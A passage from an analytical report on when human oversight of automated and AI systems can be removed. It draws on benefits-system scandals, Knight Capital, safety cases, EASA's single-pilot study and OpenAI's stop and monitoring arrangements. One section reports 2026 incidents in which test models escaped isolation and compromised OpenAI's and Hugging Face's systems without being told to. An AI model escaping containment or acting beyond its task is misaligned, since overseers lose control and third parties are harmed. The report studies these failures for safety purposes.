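Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need

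3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter, at nearly 2 million miles. Even if nobody died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 150 per 100 million miles, almost 140 times the human rate. Ordinary drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.02 deaths over the same distance, so a record without deaths would be likely whether the cars were excellent or mediocre.

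Larger fleets can collect evidence faster than the fleet in RAND's example. NHTSA estimates that Tesla has about 1,000 robotaxis. If they all drove day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 275 million miles in 15 months. But Tesla would probably update the software many times in that time, and would have to explain why miles driven by the old versions count as evidence about the new one.

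RAND compares driverless cars with ordinary drivers, so even 275 million miles without a death would not show that removing a safety driver was harmless. If cars with safety drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as ordinary drivers, a company would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that its driverless cars were as safe as the cars with safety drivers. It would also need enough miles with safety drivers to establish that lower rate, and no company is likely to pay safety drivers for hundreds of millions of miles.

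Companies therefore rely on more common events. The RAND report put reported injuries at about 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Comparing minor crashes takes even fewer miles. Tracking these events is a sensible way to find problems early, but it supports a conclusion about deaths only if their rates rise and fall with the death rate. Stopping cars from scraping bollards at walking pace does not necessarily make them better at avoiding pedestrians when driving at 60 km/h.

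## Inquiries into failures of automated decisions

After an automated system causes serious harm, courts, auditors and commissions of inquiry can demand internal emails, case files and sworn testimony. They can use this evidence to establish facts that operating records usually omit, such as which human check an organisation removed, why, and who objected.

Three well-documented failures involved Michigan's unemployment fraud system, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the trading firm Knight Capital. In all three, the software was not modern AI but followed fixed rules that people had written. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that algorithms trained on data are much less predictable than ones people program. These cases therefore cannot show how often a current AI system would make mistakes, or which mistakes it would make.

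These cases still matter because much of the harm came from what happened after the software produced its output. If a claimant never receives notice of a wrong debt and a collector takes the money anyway, the damage is the same whether a rule or a neural network calculated the debt. Fixed rules are also easier to oversee than a trained model, because staff can read them before launch and work out what they will do.

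### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. In its ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in detail how the system worked.

When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant denied acting intentionally, and the software could not judge intent. MiDAS then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency could take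 tax refunds and part of the person's wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who said she had not seen her questionnaire, received a bill for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

MiDAS made fraud findings without an examiner reviewing each one. The agency's consultants had recommended such a review, with MiDAS only proposing decisions. But they also wanted a manager to approve any decision that went against the system's proposal, which would have made it easier for examiners to agree than to disagree. They urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the punishment too harsh, though that reluctance may have been protecting people.

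A second error arose because employers often reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. The agency concluded that one claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Someone who worked for the first half of a quarter and claimed benefits for the second half would appear to have worked throughout.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and published separate results for those that MiDAS had made alone and those in which staff had some part.

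| | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Staff involved, interim results (May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Computer alone, final results (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, final results (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93% figure comes from the first review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the number reviewed and reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which are better to use because they cover every case in which the claimant had not appealed.

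### Did staff halve the error rate?

The final error rates were 85% without staff involvement and 44% with it, but these are shares of fraud findings, not of all the agency's decisions. When an investigator cleared someone whom MiDAS had flagged, there was no fraud finding to review, so comparing the two rates leaves out the investigators' successes.

The published results are consistent with investigators having cleared most of the innocent people whose cases they handled, or none of them. Suppose that 85 of every 100 people flagged in each group had not committed fraud, and that investigators never cleared anyone who had. For 44% of the investigators' findings to be wrong, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people, a catch rate of 86%. But if only 44 of every 100 people whose cases went to investigators were innocent, 44% of the findings would be wrong even if the investigators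 had cleared nobody.

The second explanation is possible because the agency did not choose cases for investigation at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, whereas MiDAS could make a finding of fraud just because a claimant had not replied. The computer-only group may therefore have included a larger share of people who had moved or stopped checking their online accounts.

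The E-value, a measure Srivastava and Sah recommend for incident data, shows how large such a difference would need to be. It is about 3.3 for the gap between 85% and 44%. Not replying could explain the whole gap if it made a case 3.3 times as likely to stay with the computer and the resulting finding 3.3 times as likely to be reversed, but not if both effects were weaker than that.

The agency's division of cases into those with and without staff involvement is also doubtful. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) lists about 28,000 cases with staff involvement and just over 20,000 without. By August the numbers were 22,589 and 40,195. In the lawsuit, an agency witness attributed one claimant's fraud findings to an examiner, but the system's log showed automatic processing that took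 a few seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A reversed finding did not always mean that someone had been wrongly refused a benefit. In most of the reversals, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals were due to missing records.

The comparison therefore cannot be used to estimate marginal risk. It does show that staff involvement was a poor safeguard, since the agency had to withdraw 44% of the findings that involved staff. In the interim results for this group, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. According to the court, staff who decided fraud cases used the same rules as the software, so they could not catch an error in those rules.

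### How long correction took in Michigan

Appeals corrected few of the errors. Claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period, and many learned of the finding only after the deadline had passed. Those who did appeal could face a long wait. A state audit found a backlog of more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds in April 2015 (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016).

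Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, but took two more years to finish reviewing them. It overturned 43,928 findings and began refunding $20.8 million, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Critics in the state legislature objected that the refunds didn't cover court costs and late-payment penalties, and that some families had gone bankrupt or lost property.

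The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. That may be roughly right, but in 2017 the agency used the same number for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose findings it later upheld. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case.

Compensation took even longer. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could seek money from the state for the violation of their rights, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In a separate federal lawsuit, an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS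 Institute, Inc* (2023).

The federal trial judge wrote that the claimants would still have shown an injury even if staff had taken part at every step, because the agency took their benefits without adequate notice or a fair chance to respond. Michigan nevertheless passed a law against finding fraud solely from discrepancies a computer has identified.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same averaging error on a larger scale. The government compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as fortnightly earnings. A woman who earned A$26,000 between July and December and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the tax year, so she would seem to owe money for the months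 when she had correctly reported no income.

The government removed staff from this process to carry out more checks. It hoped to do as many in a week as the department usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

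Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). In a passage of her report quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, she wrote that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did".

Bringing staff back did not remove the faulty rule, which complicates that conclusion. Later versions of the scheme involved staff more, according to BTW Media, but the government continued to use averaging. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the programmes that followed. About 81% of the reviews therefore took place after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the commission's view, become apparent. Not every review led to a debt, so these figures do not show how much of the harm came later.

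Tribunals repeatedly ruled against Robodebt's income averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the department did not apply the tribunal's reasoning to other people's debts. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, about three years after the first heavy public criticism. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero.

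Although Holmes blamed the removal of people, the commission's main recommendations on automated decision-making do not require a person to approve each decision. They call for a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the system works, publication of its rules so that independent experts can examine them, and a body to audit it. The commission also recommended that the department listen to front-line staff and bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials. These measures suit the failure well, because an expert could have found the error by reading the averaging rule, without opening any claimant's file. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms that followed protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes.

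### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials remained involved in the decisions and the harm was still severe. Over about a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay all their childcare benefit because of small mistakes. Many owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications an official should check. Unlike the systems in Michigan and Australia, the model learned from past cases, though it was far simpler than current AI. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explains that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The official who received a high-risk file had to look for something wrong without any explanation of the score. Under a strict reading of the law, a missing document could cost a family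 a whole year's benefit.

In its December 2020 report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state was still compensating families years later.

The process formally had several layers of human oversight, since officials could examine a file before acting and judges could overturn the result. Their failure shows that people can apply a harsh rule as consistently as software does. The model might still have harmed more families if it had acted alone, because nobody knows how many the officials spared.

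### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a trading firm, had only minutes to notice its error, while benefits agencies had months. On 1 August 2012 it installed new software that accidentally reactivated old code, and the system began sending unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost about $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped the system. The loss used up nearly all the firm's capital, and another company later bought it.

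No one could have approved the orders one by one at that speed. Useful oversight would have had to take place when the firm installed the software, or come from a monitor able to stop trading quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes failures at both points. A technician had not copied the new code to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. Once trading had gone wrong, staff first responded by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which added to the losses.

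Srivastava and Sah use this case to estimate what stronger oversight would have been worth. Applying their formula for expected loss, they calculate that emergency stops within five minutes and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced it to about $74 million:

0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million ≈ $74 million

None of these inputs measures how well oversight works. The $500 million is an estimate of the most the firm could have lost. The 0.15 probability that a failure would still cause harm under stronger oversight is an assumption. The 0.98 is supposed to be the probability that a software installation fails. Srivastava and Sah obtained it by assuming a 0.9 probability of harm without the extra oversight and working backwards from the $440 million loss.

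One loss is not enough to estimate a probability in this way. If 98% of installations failed, a firm that installed software ten times a year would expect nearly ten failures, and Knight Capital would not have lasted until 2012.

The claimed saving of 83% comes entirely from replacing 0.9 with 0.15. The 0.98 and the $500 million cancel out because they appear in the calculation both with and without stronger oversight. Using 0.5 instead of 0.15 would give an expected loss of $245 million, and using 0.05 would give about $25 million. The example therefore illustrates the formula but provides no evidence about oversight.

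The calculation also treats the emergency stop oddly. It keeps the possible loss at $500 million and lowers only the probability of harm, although a stop that works after five minutes mainly makes the loss smaller. If the firm had lost money at a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. This estimate is rough too, since losses may not have been steady and selling the unwanted shares would have cost money. But an investigator could check it against the firm's trading records, unlike the 0.15.

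By the same method, better testing without stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to $45 million, assuming that testing cut the probability of failure from 0.98 to 0.1. Because the result depends on that assumption, it does not show that testing is better than oversight. Still, a firm can often prevent a failure more cheaply than it can catch one.

### Why case reports cannot give a rate

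Governments usually hold inquiries into benefits systems that have failed, so the inquiries can't show how often removing caseworkers causes serious harm. Inquiries into three scandals would read the same whether five agencies had removed their caseworkers or 5,000 had. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to know how many organisations removed them, including those that never made the news. Srivastava and Sah make the same point about databases of AI incidents, which mostly contain highly visible failures. They propose that incident reports record how automated the system was at the time, which few do now.

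Case reports also cannot isolate the effect of oversight, because other things failed too. Robodebt's use of averaging was unlawful, so a careful official who followed instructions would still have issued unlawful debts, but more slowly. This might have greatly reduced the harm, since officials could not have issued 20,000 notices a week, but the reduction would have come from issuing fewer notices rather than catching errors. In Michigan, better notices might have helped more than an examiner, because claimants who knew about an accusation could have answered it.

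Inquiries are good evidence of how a safeguard can fail, and an organisation can use them to design tests before it removes human overseers. It can give its system the file of a person who has irregular wages, or of one who has moved house and never replies. It can also check whether a successful appeal leads anyone to correct similar cases, and time how long staff take to stop the system in a drill. Failing any of these tests would be a good reason to delay removing the overseers, though passing them all would not prove that the system is safe without them.

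Inquiries could also collect better evidence about human oversight. Michigan's agency re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings, far more than most inquiries do. If it had also re-examined a random sample of the people whom investigators cleared, and recorded why each case went to an investigator, it could have estimated much more accurately how many false accusations those investigators prevented.

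## Safety arguments for rare and catastrophic harms

Some harms are too rare to estimate from past incidents and too serious to risk in an experiment. Researchers can't run a chemical plant with and without its operators and wait for an explosion. By the rule of three, it would also take far too long to collect an accident-free record that could rule out a one-in-a-million disaster. An organisation that wants to remove human oversight from a system that could cause such harm therefore needs a safety case, a written argument that uses what is known about the system's parts to draw a conclusion about an event that has never happened.

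### What a safety case contains

British regulators have required safety cases from offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. A safety case starts with a claim about what is safe and under what conditions. An argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and evidence, such as test results, supports each one. A good safety case also lists reasons why the conclusion could be wrong even if all the evidence is accurate.

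Suppose an AI sets the chlorine dose for a town's water, with an operator on duty overnight. The water company wants to remove the operator and claims that this would not make a poisoning more likely. It argues that a poisonous dose can reach the town only if the AI orders one, a limiter on the pump fails to block it, and a sensor further along fails to close the valve. If the AI orders such a dose once a year, and tests show that each device fails one time in 1,000, the chance of a poisoning is one in a million per year.

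The concern is that both devices use the same power supply. If a fault in that supply disables both one time in 10,000, the chance of a poisoning is about one in 10,000 per year, or 100 times higher. Testing each device separately would not reveal this shared fault.

The operator makes a difference only when a dangerous dose gets past both devices. If she would catch half of those doses, removing her adds about one poisoning every 20,000 years, minus any she would have caused by setting the dose wrongly herself. The company can compare the risks with and without her even if no poisoning has ever happened. But the comparison covers only the causes of poisoning that the company has listed, and the calculation looks just as convincing when the list omits one, such as a fault in the power supply.

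### Flying with one pilot awake

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has faced a similar question about airliners. Manufacturers proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights, for two to two and a half hours at a time, while the other slept. An autopilot would be flying the aircraft throughout, so the change would remove one of its two overseers. EASA assessed whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

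Crashes are far too rare to study in a trial. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study by Dutch and German aerospace researchers for EASA, instead examines about 25 scenarios, from a fuel leak to a hijacking. For each, it considers what the second pilot contributes and whether anything could replace that contribution. It draws on two simulator experiments, a pilot survey, industry interviews and earlier research.

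| Hazard | Both pilots in the cockpit | One pilot asleep |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying falls ill or nods off | A colleague notices subtle signs in 90 seconds on average | No existing sensor detects this as reliably as a person |
| An emergency needs two people | The second pilot helps at once | The second pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking |
| The pilot flying makes a bad decision | The second pilot can catch it | The pilot has to check their own work |
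| The cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Both pilots put on masks | The sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put one on |
| The pilot flying needs the toilet | The second pilot takes over | The pilot flying must wait or wake the other |

If cabin crew checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average for someone to notice, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.

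In one more favourable result, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. However, the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. It also found that 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They could not assess the systems meant to replace the second pilot because the manufacturers had not given them details, so they did not conclude that the proposal was more dangerous. The missing information counted against the change because the manufacturers were the ones who wanted it. EASA decided that it needed more research and new technology before going further, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA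 Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists cockpit systems the agency wants first, including ones that manage workload and monitor the pilot's health.

Checking equivalence separately for each hazard may be too strict, since a slightly higher risk in one emergency could be acceptable if better-rested pilots made safer landings. But the study found little benefit to offset the added risk. It could not establish whether pilots would be better rested, and it predicted little financial benefit for airlines under existing limits on working hours.

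An organisation with an AI system can use the same method. It lists the emergencies, identifies what the overseer does in each one, and keeps the overseer until it has shown that something else does the job equally well. The grogginess finding is also a warning to any organisation that plans to replace an overseer on duty with one it would have to wake.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI says it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. One reason it gives is that AI developers have no list of hazards like the one aviation has built from a century of accidents, and a new model may do things that no earlier model did. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star". The company still wants developers to have structured safety documents before they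 continue any frontier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the safeguards such a safety case would rely on. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

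The 35-second figure supports one step in the argument, that an order to stop takes effect quickly, but it does not include the time before anybody gives the order. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert about suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those targets still apply, an hour could pass before the order to stop. An agent that acts once a second would take 3,600 actions in that hour and 35 more during the shutdown, so faster detection would help far more than a faster stop. Stopping the output also does not undo the agent's earlier actions.

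The best feature of this arrangement is that staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that the alarm is false. They therefore do not have to recognise a catastrophe in the making. The rule will cause some needless pauses, and the monitoring also requires a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the work it covers.

Two developers can reach opposite conclusions about whether they need to pause. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Days before it announced this, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause while its own safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both may be right, since they were assessing different models. Neither conclusion shows how much the companies' human overseers contribute to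 safety. To find out, a developer would have to write its safety case twice, once assuming staff are on call and once assuming only the automatic stops.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got past controls meant to isolate them, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents during evaluations.

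These incidents are strong evidence that the hazard is real. A safety case can no longer assume that a model will leave its test environment only if told to.

The incidents do not give a probability, though, because a list of incidents leaves out the cases where nothing went wrong. No one can count the escapes with confidence either, because before August OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

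The July tests were also unlike ordinary use. The models had weaker safeguards than usual and a task that involved hacking, which probably made an escape more likely. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) refers to hundreds of rogue test agents, but agents in one set of tests are too closely correlated to count separately. Even a reliable escape rate would not be enough to estimate the risk of catastrophe, because there is no data on how likely an escape is to lead to one.

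### Paying for the power to stop

Keeping the power to stop an AI system can be worthwhile even without a reliable estimate of the probability of harm. If an error cannot be undone, it can be worth keeping that power while learning more about the system, even if the person who holds it makes everyday results worse. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that a planner deciding whether to develop wild land should be slower to make an irreversible change if they expect to learn more.

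In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, the overseer added 38 errors per 10,000 decisions. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a year and might cause a disaster as harmful as 60,000 everyday errors. The overseer has a 50% chance of stopping the disaster in time. Nobody knows whether the system is safe, with no chance of a disaster, or dangerous, with a one in 500 chance each year, and the two are equally likely.

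The average chance of a disaster is then one in 1,000 a year, so the overseer prevents harm equivalent to 30 errors a year (0.001 × 0.5 × 60,000) but adds 38. Removing the overseer therefore looks better by 8 errors a year. But suppose that a year of research would reveal which kind of system it is. If it is dangerous, the overseer prevents harm equivalent to 60 errors a year and adds 38, a net benefit of 22.

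| Policy | Net errors avoided over ten years |
|---|---|
| Remove the overseer now, permanently | 0 |
| Keep the overseer for all ten years | −80 |
| Keep the overseer for a year, then remove them only if the system is safe | 91 |

The last figure combines a loss of 8 in the first year with a 50% chance of gaining 22 in each of the next nine years. Keeping the overseer for now is the best of these policies, even though the overseer does more harm than good on average.

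The result depends on removal being permanent. If the organisation could easily bring the overseer back, it could remove them at once, restore them if the research showed danger, and avoid 99 errors. The result also depends on the organisation learning more about whether the system is dangerous. That information has to come from tests and research, because even the dangerous system would usually run for centuries without a disaster, and ordinary operation would therefore reveal almost nothing.

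A bigger weakness is that the size of the disaster is a guess, so anyone can justify any overseer by imagining a large enough catastrophe. An organisation that uses this argument should publish its break-even point. Here the overseer is worth keeping if the yearly chance of a disaster that they would stop is above 38 in 60,000, or about one in 1,600. Critics can then argue about whether that chance is plausible.

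### Too slow, too costly or too easily abused

One objection is that people will not be able to use their power to stop an AI system. If the overseer in the example could stop only 10% of disasters in time, they would prevent harm equivalent to 12 errors a year even with the dangerous system, and would no longer be worth keeping. Automatic stops can make up for slow reactions, but dependence on the AI is harder to fix. A hospital that no longer employs radiologists cannot switch off its mammogram AI without leaving women unscreened, so its managers will hesitate, perhaps rightly. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

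An organisation can limit its dependence on an AI system by having staff do some of the work by hand every week and by practising shutdowns. The comparison should include the cost of these measures. If an organisation depends on the system too much to shut it down, a safety case should give no weight to the stop button.

Another reply is that people die while a useful system is delayed. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes the view that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. If 2,000 people a year die on a country's roads and driverless cars would halve that number, each year of waiting leads to 1,000 avoidable deaths. This is a strong argument against keeping a safe system off the road or making it wait for approval,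 but a much weaker one against keeping the power to stop it, since a regulator can let the cars drive and still be able to ground the fleet later. Needless stops also do harm. In the earlier example, one needless stop a year would cancel the overseer's benefit, even with the dangerous system, if it did as much harm as 25 everyday errors.

The most troubling reply is that the people who control an AI system may abuse that control. A minister who can override a benefits system could order it to cut off political opponents. When caseworkers run the system, such an order needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. An AI that always obeys its overseer would show none of the reluctance to find fraud that Michigan's staff showed, so replacing staff with it could make the public less safe even with a human in control.

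The power to stop a system is less dangerous than the power to direct it, so an organisation can give the two powers to different people. Suppose each of five officials has a 90% chance of being reached in time. If any one of them can halt the system, a halt is almost always possible, but if all five must agree, it is possible only 59% of the time. It therefore makes sense to let one person stop the system but require several to restart it or change its instructions. A government could still abuse the power to stop a system by threatening to halt a service that people need, so courts should be able to review a halt quickly and end it.

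### When each removal looks safe

Assessing systems one at a time can miss the combined effect of many organisations removing their overseers. Suppose 50 towns use AI for benefits decisions and each employs 20 caseworkers. If the AI fails in one town, that town can borrow caseworkers from the others, so the first town to dismiss its own staff loses little. Each later town can make nearly the same argument, but once all 50 have dismissed their staff, there are no caseworkers left to borrow. If the towns all bought the same AI, it may also fail everywhere at once.

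*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and institutions that still respond may lose out to competitors that don't.

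A loss of human influence in one area can cause losses in another. A company that earns money without workers can spend it on lobbying for rules that suit it, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens' consent. No AI has to rebel or malfunction for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think people could be left without the means to reverse the outcome.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a reply to a related essay, questions whether society was still organised around human flourishing before AI arrived. If it was not, AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun. That would change the baseline for judging AI's risks, but it is not a good reason to move faster with AI.

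A second objection is that AI could strengthen people's influence. The woman with the loan from her sister could use an AI to find the agency's mistake and write her appeal within minutes, which would help her as long as somebody has to take appeals seriously. A third objection is that people can have power without being needed as workers. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. But pensioners live in states that still rely on other people's work and cooperation, so their influence may not show what would happen if states didn't rely on anyone's work or cooperation.

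The paper describes a plausible mechanism but does not estimate how likely or how fast the process is. It implies that someone above the agency level should track the total, but not that any particular agency should keep its caseworkers. A government could, for example, count each year how many public services would still work after a month with their AI switched off, and compare the number with a fixed baseline.

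### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to AI. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI that far surpasses human intelligence).

The article quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month he said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

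Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accepted that AI's autonomy in building the next AI systems may need limits, and that some deployments may have to slow down or stop while people adapt to job losses. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. However, wanting AI to drive cars is consistent with not wanting it to write laws.

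Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Castro, he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Amodei, who had accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI through SpaceX, repeated his long-held view that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI, although he has backed technology to enhance the human brain.

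Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He urges people to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thinks those who share this view see the outcome as inevitable, but not necessarily good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation consistent with this, in which someone at a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was better than everyone dying.

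Amodei, Altman and Wang hardly disagree about governance itself. The harder cases are those that involve both governing and completing a task. Deciding a benefits claim, for example, is a task with a clear beginning and end, but it is also an act of government towards the claimant. None of these statements settles whether a caseworker should check the decision. They also come from people who sell AI systems, so they are evidence of what the companies want the public to think of them, and perhaps of what they intend, but not of how risky their systems are.

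At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show at each threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. Like EASA's approach, this requires the developer that wants to proceed to provide the proof. But EASA could compare any replacement for the second pilot with a colleague who notices trouble in 90 seconds, whereas the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass.

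## Assessments that developers make of their own systems

Much of the published evidence about the risks of AI systems is self-assessment by the companies that build them or the organisations that use them. Examples include Anthropic's tests of its automatic check and Doctronic's figures on prescription renewals. Both companies stand to gain when their systems act without human approval. The conclusion of a self-assessment can be unreliable even if every number in it is true, because the people who want a particular answer also choose the baseline, the cases and the harms to count.

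### One data set, two verdicts

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know whether it can stop requiring caseworkers to approve its AI's output. It records the AI's output and the caseworker's final decision for 12,000 claims, and independent assessors score both. Half the claims arrived in weeks when each caseworker had 120 files a day, and half in weeks when each had 40. A quarter of the claims were unclear because documents were missing or the claimant's income was irregular.

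| | Claims | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear files, 120 a day | 4,500 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Clear files, 40 a day | 4,500 | 45 | 18 | 22 |
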